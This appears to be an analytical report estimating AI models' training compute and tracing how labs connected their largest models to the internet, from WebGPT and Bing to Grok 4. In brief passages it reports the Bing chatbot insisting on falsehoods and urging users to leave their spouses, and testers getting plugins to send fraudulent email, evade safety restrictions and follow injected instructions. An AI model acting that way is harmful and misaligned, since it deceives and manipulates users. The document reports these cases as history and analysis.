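A factor of two is 0.30 OOM, so one such error doesn't change a model's placement if the model is more than 0.30 OOM from the line. Grok 3 is just far enough above it. If Grok 3's true figure is half of Epoch's, it used 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still above the line of 2 × 10^26. If GPT-4's true figure is double the estimate, the line rises to 4 × 10^26, and Grok 3 is still above it. But if both errors occur together, Grok 3 has only 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP against a line of 4 × 10^26, and both it and Grok 4 fall below the line.

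Estimation errors are less likely to change which models pass the 2-OOM threshold. If Grok 4 used twice its estimated compute and GPT-4 used half, Grok 4 would have exactly 100 times GPT-4's compute, which only just reaches the threshold. No model in the table would reach it with smaller errors.

If the leaked hardware figures are right, GPT-4's training compute is unlikely to be as much as twice Epoch's estimate. Even at 100% utilisation, 25,000 A100s could do no more than 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and a realistic utilisation of 30–50% gives between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10^25. This range is much narrower than the one implied by the "Speculative" label in Epoch's database, which stands for a 90% range of 31 times in either direction. Taken literally, the label allows up to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which might make GPT-4 bigger than Grok 4, but it is a broad category that Epoch applies to estimates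 of this kind.

Some errors also cancel out. Item 3 is about the ratio between two models, so utilisation doesn't affect it if xAI and OpenAI achieved the same rate. The ratio then depends only on the hardware, which at full speed would have performed 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 and 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The ratio is about 11, or 1.05 OOMs, which is much closer to the threshold than Epoch's figures suggest.

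Suppose that Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 3 each have a 90% chance of being within a factor of three either way, the tightest band in its database, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a log scale. Grok 3 then has about an 81% chance of being more than ten times GPT-4's size. If the band is a factor of two, the chance is about 92%. The hardware comparison suggests a lower chance, so about 80% seems fair for the operations xAI actually performed. The chance that a judge would rule Grok 3 large enough should be higher, because the judge will most likely just divide Epoch's point estimate for Grok 3 by its point estimate for GPT-4.

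This method can't settle whether GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is large enough. OpenAI described it as roughly a tenfold scale-up of GPT-4, which would put it on the line. Epoch's estimate from test scores is less than a third of that, but an error that large is within the method's 90% range. According to Transformer, reviewers widely found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and the method underestimates the compute of disappointing models. But a developer may count better algorithms toward a tenfold scale-up, in which case the number of operations grew by less. GPT-4.5 is too close to the line to decide the question on its own.

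Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is more likely to be below the threshold than its position in the table suggests. Epoch marks the estimate as speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and the top of that range only just reaches the threshold.

A forecaster shouldn't count a model as large enough just because it is newer or better known or has a higher version number. Transformer reported, citing Epoch, that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT releases were each about 100 times the size of the one before, and at that pace GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. If GPT-4.5 is on or below the 1-OOM line, GPT-5 is probably below it, unless its later training made up the difference.

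### What counts as training

Ten years ago, training was mostly a single process, and it was easy to tell which operations were part of it. Developers now follow pretraining with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. They also train models on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote.

Reinforcement learning is taking a growing share of the computing power used in training. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI reported using ten times as much computing power on it for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Reinforcement learning operations belong in the total because they either change the model's parameters, as pretraining does, or help generate the attempts that those changes depend on. California's act also counts them.

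But reinforcement learning produces fewer operations per chip. The model spends most of the time writing its attempts, which leaves much of each chip idle, and Epoch assumes utilisation of only 5–20%. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would do between 3.8 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning in 90 days, compared with 2.3 to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining at 30–50% utilisation. So if a developer says it spent as much chip time on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, that doesn't mean the FLOP count doubled.

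The choice of which training compute to count probably makes no difference for the Grok models. Epoch's totals for Grok 3 and Grok 4 differ by 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the whole difference is reinforcement learning, it makes up less than a tenth of Grok 4's total, and Grok 4 passes the first threshold without it. The choice will matter more for a model like GPT-5, which had a smaller pretraining run and a lot of post-training.

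Synthetic data is harder to deal with. Suppose a large model with 500 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens for a smaller model to learn from. Writing each token takes about two operations per active parameter, since there is no backward pass, so the text takes 10^25 FLOP, or half the compute used to train GPT-4. The sensible rule is to count only operations spent on training the model itself, and to leave out text generation by other models as well as the developer's experiments and abandoned runs. If the text generation counted toward the smaller model, the large model's own training should count too, and then every small model that learned from a large one would itself be classed as large.

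A judge who prefers another rule may be able to apply it without starting again, because a March 2026 copy of Epoch's database on DataHub, a site that hosts public datasets, has separate columns for fine-tuning, for post-training (everything after pretraining) and, in its table of frontier models, for generating synthetic data. Epoch's main compute figure includes the compute used to train any pretrained model that the developer built on. A new version of Grok 3 that took only a little extra training would therefore count as at least as large as Grok 3 for item 3, although Epoch wouldn't list it as a separate large training run.

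### Models since Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. More than a year later, in September 2026, Epoch AI still described it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even that estimate is soft. Epoch AI scaled it up from what it knew about Grok 3, arrived at 246 million H100-hours, and warned that xAI's public statements were often vague. At the 16-bit peak speed, this many hours would again require high utilisation, about 57%, to reach 5 × 10^26. Some people have suggested that xAI completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer calls the claim dubious. Even if it were true, the model would have only half the compute needed for the 2-OOM line.

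There is little evidence of how much compute was used to train the leading closed models of 2026. None of the ten newest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, dated between mid-September and mid-November 2026, estimates the training compute of a 2026 closed model. One of them compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but only on benchmarks.

The companies' chip fleets give some indirect evidence. A lab needs about 65,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation to reach the 1-OOM line. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and he thought it might already have passed a million by that autumn. With a million chips, a run that reached the 1-OOM line would take less than 7% of the fleet for three months. It would be strange if none of the leading labs had done a run this large by late 2026.

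Having enough chips to reach the threshold doesn't mean that a company trained any particular model above it. OpenAI could have reached the threshold for GPT-5 with about 13% of the chips You thinks it had in early 2025, but it apparently chose a smaller run. Companies also need their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models) combined. These totals set a ceiling on any single training run, but they don't show how close a company came to it.

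Reaching the second threshold would take about 650,000 H100s running for the same 90 days, or a smaller number of newer, faster chips. That is most of a million-chip fleet, so concluding that a 2026 model has reached it would require direct evidence.

### Whether compute still tracks capability

The 2023 list measured models by compute because people expected larger models to be more capable and so more dangerous. Models trained with more compute do generally perform better, according to Epoch's guides. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. And an operation count doesn't depend on the choice of tests, whereas a developer can prepare a model for a popular benchmark.

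But the relationship between training compute and capability holds best among models built with similar methods at about the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Grok 3*, the model ranked sixth of 102 on Epoch's index of general capability when it came out, and has since fallen to 133rd of 240. By Epoch's published estimates, only Grok 4 has used more training compute. Most of the 132 models now ahead of Grok 3 therefore used less compute than it did, unless about half of them had larger, undocumented training runs.

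Models trained with less compute also performed as well as some large models of the same period. You believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the popular name for an update of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-4.5's if the tenfold figure is right. Evaluators also didn't find Grok 4, another large model, markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

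The main reason is *algorithmic efficiency*, or how much performance a developer gets from each operation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 31 million for Llama 3.1 405B a few months earlier, and its strong performance surprised the industry. Epoch also reports that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. These figures don't measure the rate of progress in training, because prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition, but they do show how much any such rate depends on the task.

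Even moderate gains in training efficiency would change what the thresholds mean. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year. After three years, it has fallen 27-fold, and a developer could match the performance that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 with about 7 × 10^24, a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The threefold rate is only an illustration, but at any rate close to it, the 1-OOM line no longer separates unusually capable models from ordinary ones.

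None of this changes how a judge should rule, because item 3 is worded in terms of compute, but it makes the answer less useful as a measure of how careful developers are. A lab could connect the world's most capable model to the internet without triggering item 3 if it trained the model efficiently enough, and a mediocre model would trigger it if the lab used compute wastefully. Anyone assessing developers' caution would also need to check whether the most capable models of the day are online, whatever their size.

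## Cases from 2021 to 2024: models up to GPT-4's scale

By the end of 2024, nearly every leading AI developer had connected at least one of its models to the internet. These cases can't settle item 3, because no known model from these years had ten times GPT-4's training compute. They do show what developers did with their largest models at the time, and how long they waited before connecting them.

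### BlenderBot 2.0

Facebook, now Meta, released the chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 on 16 July 2021 with internet search built in, so that it could use information newer than its training data. Facebook AI's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) illustrates the need for this with an example from American football. GPT-3 and the first BlenderBot still placed Tom Brady at the New England Patriots, although he had since won the 2021 Super Bowl with Tampa Bay.

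One part of BlenderBot 2.0 wrote a search query from the conversation so far. The chatbot then added the documents it got back to the conversation and wrote its reply. Facebook tried two sources, a stored copy of the internet and Microsoft's Bing. Research engineer Kurt Shuster explained in Engadget's *Facebook's BlenderBot chat AI no longer has the mental capacity* that replies in the Bing version drew on the top few results. Both sources gave BlenderBot 2.0 only search-index access, so it counts as connected only under the loose reading.

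Search seems to have helped. Human evaluators found factual errors in 9.1% of the first BlenderBot's replies and 3.0% of BlenderBot 2.0's. According to *BlenderBot 2.0*, a page on ParlAI, Facebook's platform for dialogue research, the 3.0% figure is for the model when it used internet search. When the same model could choose between searching the internet, searching its own memory and doing neither, the figure was 6.0%. A version with 400 million parameters made errors in 5.8% of replies when it searched, a lower rate than that of the first BlenderBot, which had 2.7 billion parameters. This version also had newer training data, so the improvement can't all be credited to search.

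Facebook trained the model to label replies as potentially unsafe so that other software could catch them. Facebook AI acknowledged that drawing on the internet "brings new safety challenges" but released the complete model. The largest version had under a sixtieth of GPT-3's parameters, so this case is weak evidence about how a company treats its biggest models.

### WebGPT

WebGPT is better evidence because OpenAI built it on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, whose training run was still within a factor of ten of the largest when WebGPT appeared in December 2021. WebGPT is the first frontier-scale model in this record with live web access.

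OpenAI wanted to stop GPT-3 from making things up when a task called for obscure facts, and to have it give answers that people could check. When an answer includes quotations from its sources, someone judging it can compare each claim with the passage behind it instead of researching the topic from scratch.

The browser was text-only. At each step the model received a summary containing the question, the passages it had saved, its past actions, the visible part of the current page and the number of actions it had left. It had to reply with one of a few commands.

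| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens the page behind the link |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some text appears |
| Quote | Saves a passage as a reference |
| Scroll, top, back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End | Stops browsing, with or without an answer |

The software carried out the command and sent the model a new summary. The model carried nothing else over from one step to the next. Anything it wrote other than a valid command had no effect but still used up a turn. After browsing, the model received the question and its saved passages and wrote an answer with references.

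One example from Nakano and colleagues is a question about training the local crows to bring gifts. According to the browser's record, the model searched, clicked through to a birdwatching blog, quoted from it and went back to the results. The results came from Bing's index, but when the model clicked, a program fetched the page from the website itself, which makes this live access.

#### How OpenAI trained it

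GPT-3 couldn't use the browser at first because it hadn't been trained on the commands. OpenAI hired 56 contractors, who supplied 6,209 demonstrations of answering questions with the same browser. They also supplied 21,548 comparisons, choosing the better of two answers from the model each time. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10, which implies about 5,100 hours of work in total, a small expense for a company that could afford GPT-3.

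Training started with imitation: the model learned to predict the command that a human had issued in the same situation. OpenAI then trained a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers so that the difference between two scores gives the chance that a person prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A one-point lead means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time.

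OpenAI tried two ways of using these scores. In reinforcement learning, it trained the browsing model to earn higher scores. In *best-of-n*, the model answered the same question several times and OpenAI kept the highest-scoring answer. Best-of-n worked better. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-only model 68% of the time, against 58% for the model with reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues suggest this is partly because the web is unpredictable, and a system with 64 attempts can visit many more sites and judge afterwards which were worthwhile. Each attempt could take up to 100 actions, so a single question could involve up to 6,400.

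#### How its answers compared with human ones

People preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, OpenAI removed the references so that judges couldn't tell which answers came from the model.

The 56% is the more informative figure because the demonstrators had the same browser and instructions as the model, while Reddit users were writing for fun and often briefly. The lead is narrow, given that two contractors judging the same pair of answers agreed only 73% of the time. The judges checked whether the sources supported each claim but didn't research whether the sources were right.

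WebGPT sometimes trusted bad sources. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that people who believe common myths will answer wrongly, 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative. When asked about dreaming of something and making a wish, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. GPT-3 answered the same question with "no comment." Overall, WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on the test but worse than people.

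Trivia questions give the clearest measure of what web access added. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer them with and without WebGPT's output, and it scored 69.5% with the output and 58.7% without it. A gain of about 11 points from a prototype browser gives a developer a strong reason to connect its next model too.

The main safeguards were the browser's limits on forms and links. OpenAI also blocked Reddit and Quora, but that was to stop the model from copying answers. It never sold WebGPT as a product, so the case counts only under the loose reading. Some safety researchers objected to the model's live internet access during training.

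### LaMDA, BlenderBot 3 and Sparrow

Google and Meta ran similar experiments over the next year. Google had announced LaMDA, a model for conversation, in May 2021. A research paper in January 2022 described how LaMDA drafted a reply, sent queries to a search tool and revised the draft using the results. Google added this step to make replies more accurate, and used a filter to discard candidate replies with low safety scores.

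VentureBeat also covered a model from DeepMind, Google's sister company, that answered questions using the top 20 Google Search results. The researchers reported accuracy gains of up to 30% on questions that a single paragraph could answer. Models of every size improved, so search remains useful as models grow.

In August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3, another chatbot that searched the internet, to the public. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, according to ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*. Meta offered that version only on request but let anyone download the smaller ones. It planned to publish conversations from the demonstration site for other researchers (Meta AI, 2022).

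DeepMind was more careful a month later with Sparrow, which could search Google for evidence to support its answers. DeepMind trained it to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be a person, and then asked people to trick it into breaking them. They succeeded 8% of the time. When people asked it factual questions, they judged that it gave a plausible answer with supporting evidence 78% of the time. DeepMind called Sparrow a research model and never released it.

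All of these systems searched an index, and none could act on a website. Search wasn't yet a standard feature of chatbots, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT without web access on 30 November 2022.

### GPT-4 in Bing and in ChatGPT

Microsoft launched a new version of Bing with a chatbot on 7 February 2023. Microsoft (2023) promised better search and more complete answers, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that AI would change every kind of software, starting with search. Competition was plainly a motive too. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft unveils new AI-powered upgrade for Bing search engine with OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2023).

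Microsoft didn't name the model behind the new Bing until 14 March, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable language model of its day. Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi then wrote that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had already used an early version of GPT-4. GeekWire noted that people had largely assumed this.

Bing's chatbot had search-index access, meaning that it wrote its answers from what the search engine found. Microsoft built the connection, but OpenAI must have known about it, having supplied Microsoft, its closest partner, with an unreleased model for this purpose. Under the loose reading, this counts as a deliberate connection by both companies.

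At first, Microsoft's chatbot insisted that false statements were true and tried to persuade users to leave their spouses (Fortune, 2023). Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, because long conversations seemed to be causing the problems, but it kept the model connected to the web.

#### ChatGPT without browsing

The first contrary case is OpenAI's own ChatGPT, where GPT-4 launched without browsing and with knowledge that mostly ended in September 2021. OpenAI was slow to release GPT-4 in any form. The *GPT-4 System Card* puts the end of training in August 2022, about seven months before the release. During those months, one of OpenAI's outside testers connected the model to a web search tool.

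Nine days after the release came OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the announcement of a set of tools for ChatGPT. Users had been asking for them since ChatGPT launched, OpenAI wrote, and a model that could read the web could talk about the present. OpenAI also thought that a model which did thorough research and showed its sources would help with alignment. The announcement covered three tools with very different access:

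- **A web browser**, which The Decoder traced back to WebGPT. It could send only GET requests, so it couldn't submit forms. It ran separately from OpenAI's other systems and obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid.
- **Third-party plugins** from companies such as Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable. The company wrote a description of its service, and the model read it and decided when to send a request. These could do more than fetch information, and OpenAI's examples included booking flights and ordering food.
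- **A code interpreter**, in which the model wrote and ran programs. OpenAI blocked its internet access completely. It conceded that this made the tool less useful but thought it "the right initial tradeoff".

OpenAI was thus deciding tool by tool how much access to allow, and it was strictest about code, where the model could do the most. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send spam or fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions. They also found sophisticated *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the model in material it reads. OpenAI responded by restricting risky behaviour and giving users access gradually, starting with a small group.

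That first group could not browse with GPT-4. In late April the option was called "GPT-3.5 with browsing", according to Windows Central's *The latest ChatGPT feature rolling out brings it closer to Bing Chat*, so OpenAI tried live access on the weaker model first. On 12 May, OpenAI began giving browsing and more than 70 plugins to all subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, according to Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything*. Subscribers could now browse with GPT-4, 59 days after its release. This is the first connection of a GPT-4-scale model that clearly meets the strict reading.

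### OpenAI withdraws browsing and brings it back

On 3 July 2023, 52 days into the beta, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing feature. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the model might provide the full text of a web page if a user asked for it. NBC Washington reported that people were using the feature to read articles behind paywalls. In a help page that CMSWire quoted, OpenAI's Michael Schade wrote that the company wanted "to do right by content owners".

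Browsing returned on 27 September, after 86 days, and left beta on 17 October. By then website owners could opt out.

OpenAI's withdrawal of browsing deserves some weight because it is the only time in these four years that a leading developer took a large model's web access away from the public. But OpenAI did it to protect publishers, and nobody claimed that the model had done anything dangerous online. GPT-4 stayed connected through Bing throughout. Three days after withdrawing browsing, OpenAI started rolling out the code interpreter, which still had no network connection.

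Item 3 is about whether a lab connects a model, so 52 days of public access would be enough for a judge to rule yes, even though access was then interrupted. The episode matters more for forecasting, because it shows that a legal or commercial dispute can interrupt access even when the developer has no safety objection. A similar dispute just before a deadline could delay a connection until after it.

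### Bard, Meta AI and Grok

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, at first running on a small version of LaMDA. Google said Bard drew on information from the web to give fresh answers. Early users had to join a waiting list, and a button let them check an answer with an ordinary Google search. In September, Google added extensions that let Bard search a user's own email and documents if the user agreed. This made any leak more serious, because those files are private and web pages are public.

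Meta announced its assistant, Meta AI, on 27 September 2023. It ran on a model derived from Llama 2 and got current information from Bing. Meta placed it inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, which brought internet-connected models to more people.

xAI's Grok followed in November 2023. Its selling point was real-time knowledge from posts on X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns. xAI offered it to a small group of users first and warned that it could still produce false information. Posts on X can be minutes old and anyone can write them, which makes them a much easier route for planting false claims, or instructions, than a search engine's top results.

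Bard, Meta AI and Grok all had search when they first went on sale or on trial, so there was no gap between release and connection. Their access was to a search index, so they support only the loose reading.

### ChatGPT search and Claude's computer use

OpenAI launched ChatGPT search on 31 October 2024, after testing a prototype over the summer. Its reason was that finding a good answer on the web often took several searches. The underlying model, GPT-4o, had been able to browse since its release in May and could already decide when to do so, so this was not its first connection to the internet. The launch added a button that let users start a search themselves. By December, OpenAI's release notes listed search alongside drawing and data analysis as an ordinary part of a chat.

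Nine days before ChatGPT search launched, Anthropic had released a feature that went much further. *Computer use* let a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate a computer as a person would. The model received pictures of the screen and replied with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. If the computer had a web browser and a connection, Claude could do whatever a human visitor to a website could. But it wasn't very good at operating computers. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks on which people usually score above 70%.

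Anthropic said it released computer use so early because it would rather face the safety problems with a model that wasn't yet very dangerous than with a stronger one. It added classifiers to detect misuse and steered the model away from posting on social media and registering web domains. It advised customers to run the feature on an isolated virtual machine, limit it to a list of approved sites and have a person confirm important actions.

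The computer belonged to the customer, but Anthropic published a working example that included a virtual machine with a browser and the program that carried out Claude's clicks. Anthropic therefore wrote the software that put Claude online, so this case counts under the strict reading.

### Claude's late web search

Anthropic was the main exception to the rush in 2023 to give models web search. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4, and described it as self-contained. Users could paste in text from the web, but Claude would answer without searching. Anthropic didn't add built-in web search until just over two years later, on 20 March 2025, for paying users in the United States.

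Anthropic's concern with safety only partly explains why it added web search late, because it had released computer use, which carried more risk, five months earlier. Not having a search engine can't be the whole reason either, because OpenAI and Meta didn't have one and used Bing. Perhaps Anthropic thought search in its chatbot was less urgent because it earned most of its money from businesses using its API. Those customers could already connect Claude to search tools themselves, and several did.

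Whatever the reason, Anthropic, a leading developer, kept its main consumer product disconnected from the internet for two years in a fiercely competitive market and survived. This is evidence against the view that competition forces every lab to connect every model at once. It gives less support to a forecast that a lab will *never* connect a large model, since Anthropic eventually did so.

A smaller exception came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, without browsing. OpenAI described it as an early model that still lacked many of ChatGPT's features, and gave no sign in that explanation that it thought browsing with o1 was too dangerous.

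### How the delay and the level of access changed

The wait between releasing a model and connecting it to the internet mostly disappeared. For GPT-3 it was about a year and a half, and even then only researchers had the connected version. For the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT it was four to five months. For GPT-4 it was 59 days in ChatGPT, while Bing had connected the model before its release. In 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o with browsing on the first day.

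The likely reason is that the browsing tool is part of the product, not of any one model. OpenAI spent months building and testing a browser in 2023, but later models could use the existing one. After that, releasing a model without web access needed an explanation, as it did with o1-preview. This is good evidence that a lab with a connected product will connect its next model, but weaker evidence about what a lab will do if it decides a model is too dangerous for its usual product.

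The level of access rose less steadily. WebGPT could open live pages in 2021, but most of the products that followed used a search index. The largest increase came in October 2024, when Claude became able to click and type on live sites. WebGPT's main protection was built into its browser, while much of the protection around computer use depended on classifiers and on customers following advice.

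The cases come from six corporate groups that watched one another closely, and at least five of the systems relied on Microsoft's search engine, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them as a dozen independent trials. The table also includes only cases that companies chose to publicise, so it would omit a model that a developer kept offline and never mentioned.

| Model and product | Model released | Connected | Level of access | Developer's reason | Main safeguards |
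|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2.0 | 16 July 2021 | Same day | Search index | Out-of-date knowledge | Warning label on unsafe replies |
| GPT-3 in WebGPT | 2020 | December 2021, research only | Live pages | Accurate answers that people can check | No forms, existing links only |
| LaMDA | Announced May 2021 | By January 2022, research only | Search index | Accuracy | Safety filter on replies |
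| BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | Same month | Search index | Useful, up-to-date conversation | Largest version on request only |
| Sparrow | Never released | September 2022, research only | Search index | Evidence for answers | 23 rules, adversarial testing |
| GPT-4 in Bing | 14 March 2023 | 7 February 2023 | Search index | Better search | Limited preview, later short conversations |
| GPT-4 in ChatGPT | 14 March 2023 | 12 May 2023, withdrawn 3 July to 27 September | Live pages, plus actions through plugins | User demand, current information | GET requests only in the browser, gradual rollout |
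| LaMDA in Bard | 21 March 2023 | Same day | Search index | Fresh answers | Waiting list, button for checking answers |
| Llama 2 derivative in Meta AI | 27 September 2023 | Same day | Search index | Current information | Adversarial testing |
| Grok | November 2023 | Same month | Posts on X and search | Real-time knowledge | Small first group of users |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 13 May 2024 | Same day, built-in search from 31 October | Search index and live pages | Fewer searches for the user | Links to sources, opt-out for websites |
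| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | 22 October 2024 | Same day | Acting on live sites | Meet safety problems while models are weaker | Classifiers, advice to isolate the machine |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 20 March 2025 | Web search | Current information | Citations, paying US users first |

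## Cases since 2025: models above GPT-4's scale

In February 2025, xAI and OpenAI each released a model that may have been trained with ten times GPT-4's compute, and both models could search the web at release. xAI released a third such model, Grok 4, in July. The answer to the 1-OOM question for 2025 depends on these three models.

### Grok 3

xAI presented Grok 3 in a live stream on Monday 17 February 2025. Musk said there that pretraining had finished in early January, according to OODA Loop's *Musk Debuts Grok-3 AI Chatbot to Rival OpenAI, DeepSeek*, so the company went from pretraining to a public product in about six weeks.

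xAI's written announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), is dated 19 February and describes the models as "equipped with code interpreters and internet access". The main product with this access was DeepSearch, which xAI called its first agent. When a user asked a question, DeepSearch gathered material, weighed conflicting claims and wrote a report. Subscribers to X's Premium+ plan got DeepSearch immediately. Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) reported that xAI presented it as a new kind of search engine that could already do some of what an agent does.

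xAI clearly intended DeepSearch to use the web and released it to people outside the company. The level of access is a bit less clear, because xAI didn't say whether DeepSearch opened pages on the websites themselves or read stored copies. The phrase "internet access" and the promise of real-time news both suggest live access. xAI had published a risk management framework the week before, but announced no safeguards specific to DeepSearch's use of the web.

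xAI also claimed to have trained Grok 3 with ten times the compute of "previous state-of-the-art models". It didn't name those models, and this was a sales pitch, but the claim fits Epoch's estimate that Grok 3 had about 23 times GPT-4's compute.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 to ChatGPT Pro subscribers and developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) lists search among the features available in ChatGPT that day. Voice, video and screen sharing weren't ready. Two years earlier, GPT-4 didn't get a browser until 59 days after its release.

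Developers using the API could let GPT-4.5 request tools they supplied, but OpenAI's list of API features at launch didn't include built-in search. The relevant internet connection is therefore the one in ChatGPT.

It is harder to tell whether GPT-4.5 is large enough. OpenAI called it the company's largest model but declined to give its size or training compute (Axios, *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet*, 2025). According to a document leaked before the launch, it improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x" (Geek News Central, *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.5*, 2025). This efficiency claim doesn't establish that OpenAI used ten times as many operations.

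The evidence about the hardware is better. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The log-scale midpoint is 2.6 × 10^26, slightly above the 1-OOM line. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying the run needed more compute than one cluster could supply.

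Epoch's estimate from test scores is much lower, though, and its cost figures imply amounts of compute on both sides of the line. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a figure of about $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining, but elsewhere suggests a cost slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $200 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and $450 million would buy 3.2 × 10^26. A 60% chance that GPT-4.5 is above the line seems fair.

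GPT-4.5 is weak evidence about caution because OpenAI already had more capable models when it connected this one, its largest, to the internet. In the leaked document, OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Grok 4

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced the model on 9 July 2025, with "real-time search integration" available at once to paying subscribers and through the API. xAI had used reinforcement learning to teach Grok 4 when to use tools, including web browsing. The model chose its own search queries and could keep searching until it had what it needed.

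In the announcement's main example, a user half remembers a popular post about a word puzzle involving legs. Grok 4 searches X, filters by date and number of likes, looks up the puzzle's answers on the web, and returns to X to find the post. Its searches cover the period up to 9 July, the day of the launch, so it isn't relying on training data or an old copy of the web.

The day after the launch, Willison (2025) noted in *Grok 4* that the model sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts when asked about controversial topics. This outside report confirmed that the search tool worked for ordinary customers as well as in the company's own demonstrations, and that it was affecting what they read in a way they might not expect. Microsoft later offered Grok 4 to its own cloud customers, also with web search.

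The evidence for live access is stronger for Grok 4 than for Grok 3 because xAI said it trained Grok 4 to browse the web. The puzzle example drew on results from The New York Times, Mashable and CNET as well as X, which a strict judge might not count as an outside website because Musk controls both X and xAI.

### Resolving the question for 2025

The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch's data came out in February 2025. If only public releases count, no lab had connected a large enough model before 1 January 2025 and xAI had done so by 31 December, so the answer depends on whether "by 2025" means the start or the end of the year. The release date doesn't settle the answer if connections inside a company also count, because a lab could have connected a model internally before releasing it.

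Item 3 requires twice that much compute. This doesn't affect Grok 3, but it means the first model in Epoch's list isn't necessarily the first to meet the condition.

The bigger problem is that Epoch dates models by release, which comes after training finishes. The release date is right for the strict reading, but the loose reading depends on when the model first existed. Grok 3 was still in pretraining at New Year, and there is no sign that xAI connected an unfinished version to the internet.

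GPT-4.5 could have qualified earlier. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training run probably began in May 2024 and ended that September. ChatGPT search launched on 31 October, so OpenAI probably had both a pretrained GPT-4.5 and a working search tool for the last two months of 2024, and its staff could easily have tried them together. Similarly, one of OpenAI's outside testers had connected GPT-4 to a search tool months before GPT-4's release.

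Suppose, as a guess, that there was a 70% chance that someone made the connection with OpenAI's approval before the new year. Multiplying this by the 60% chance that GPT-4.5 is large enough gives a 42% chance that the correct answer is yes under the loose reading, even for the earlier deadline. Nobody outside OpenAI could see this, so a council would have to rule no unless OpenAI disclosed what it had done.

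| Meaning of "by 2025" | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January 2025 | No | No on public evidence, though GPT-4.5 may have qualified in private |
| By 31 December 2025 | Yes, if at least one of the three models is large enough | Yes, on the same condition |

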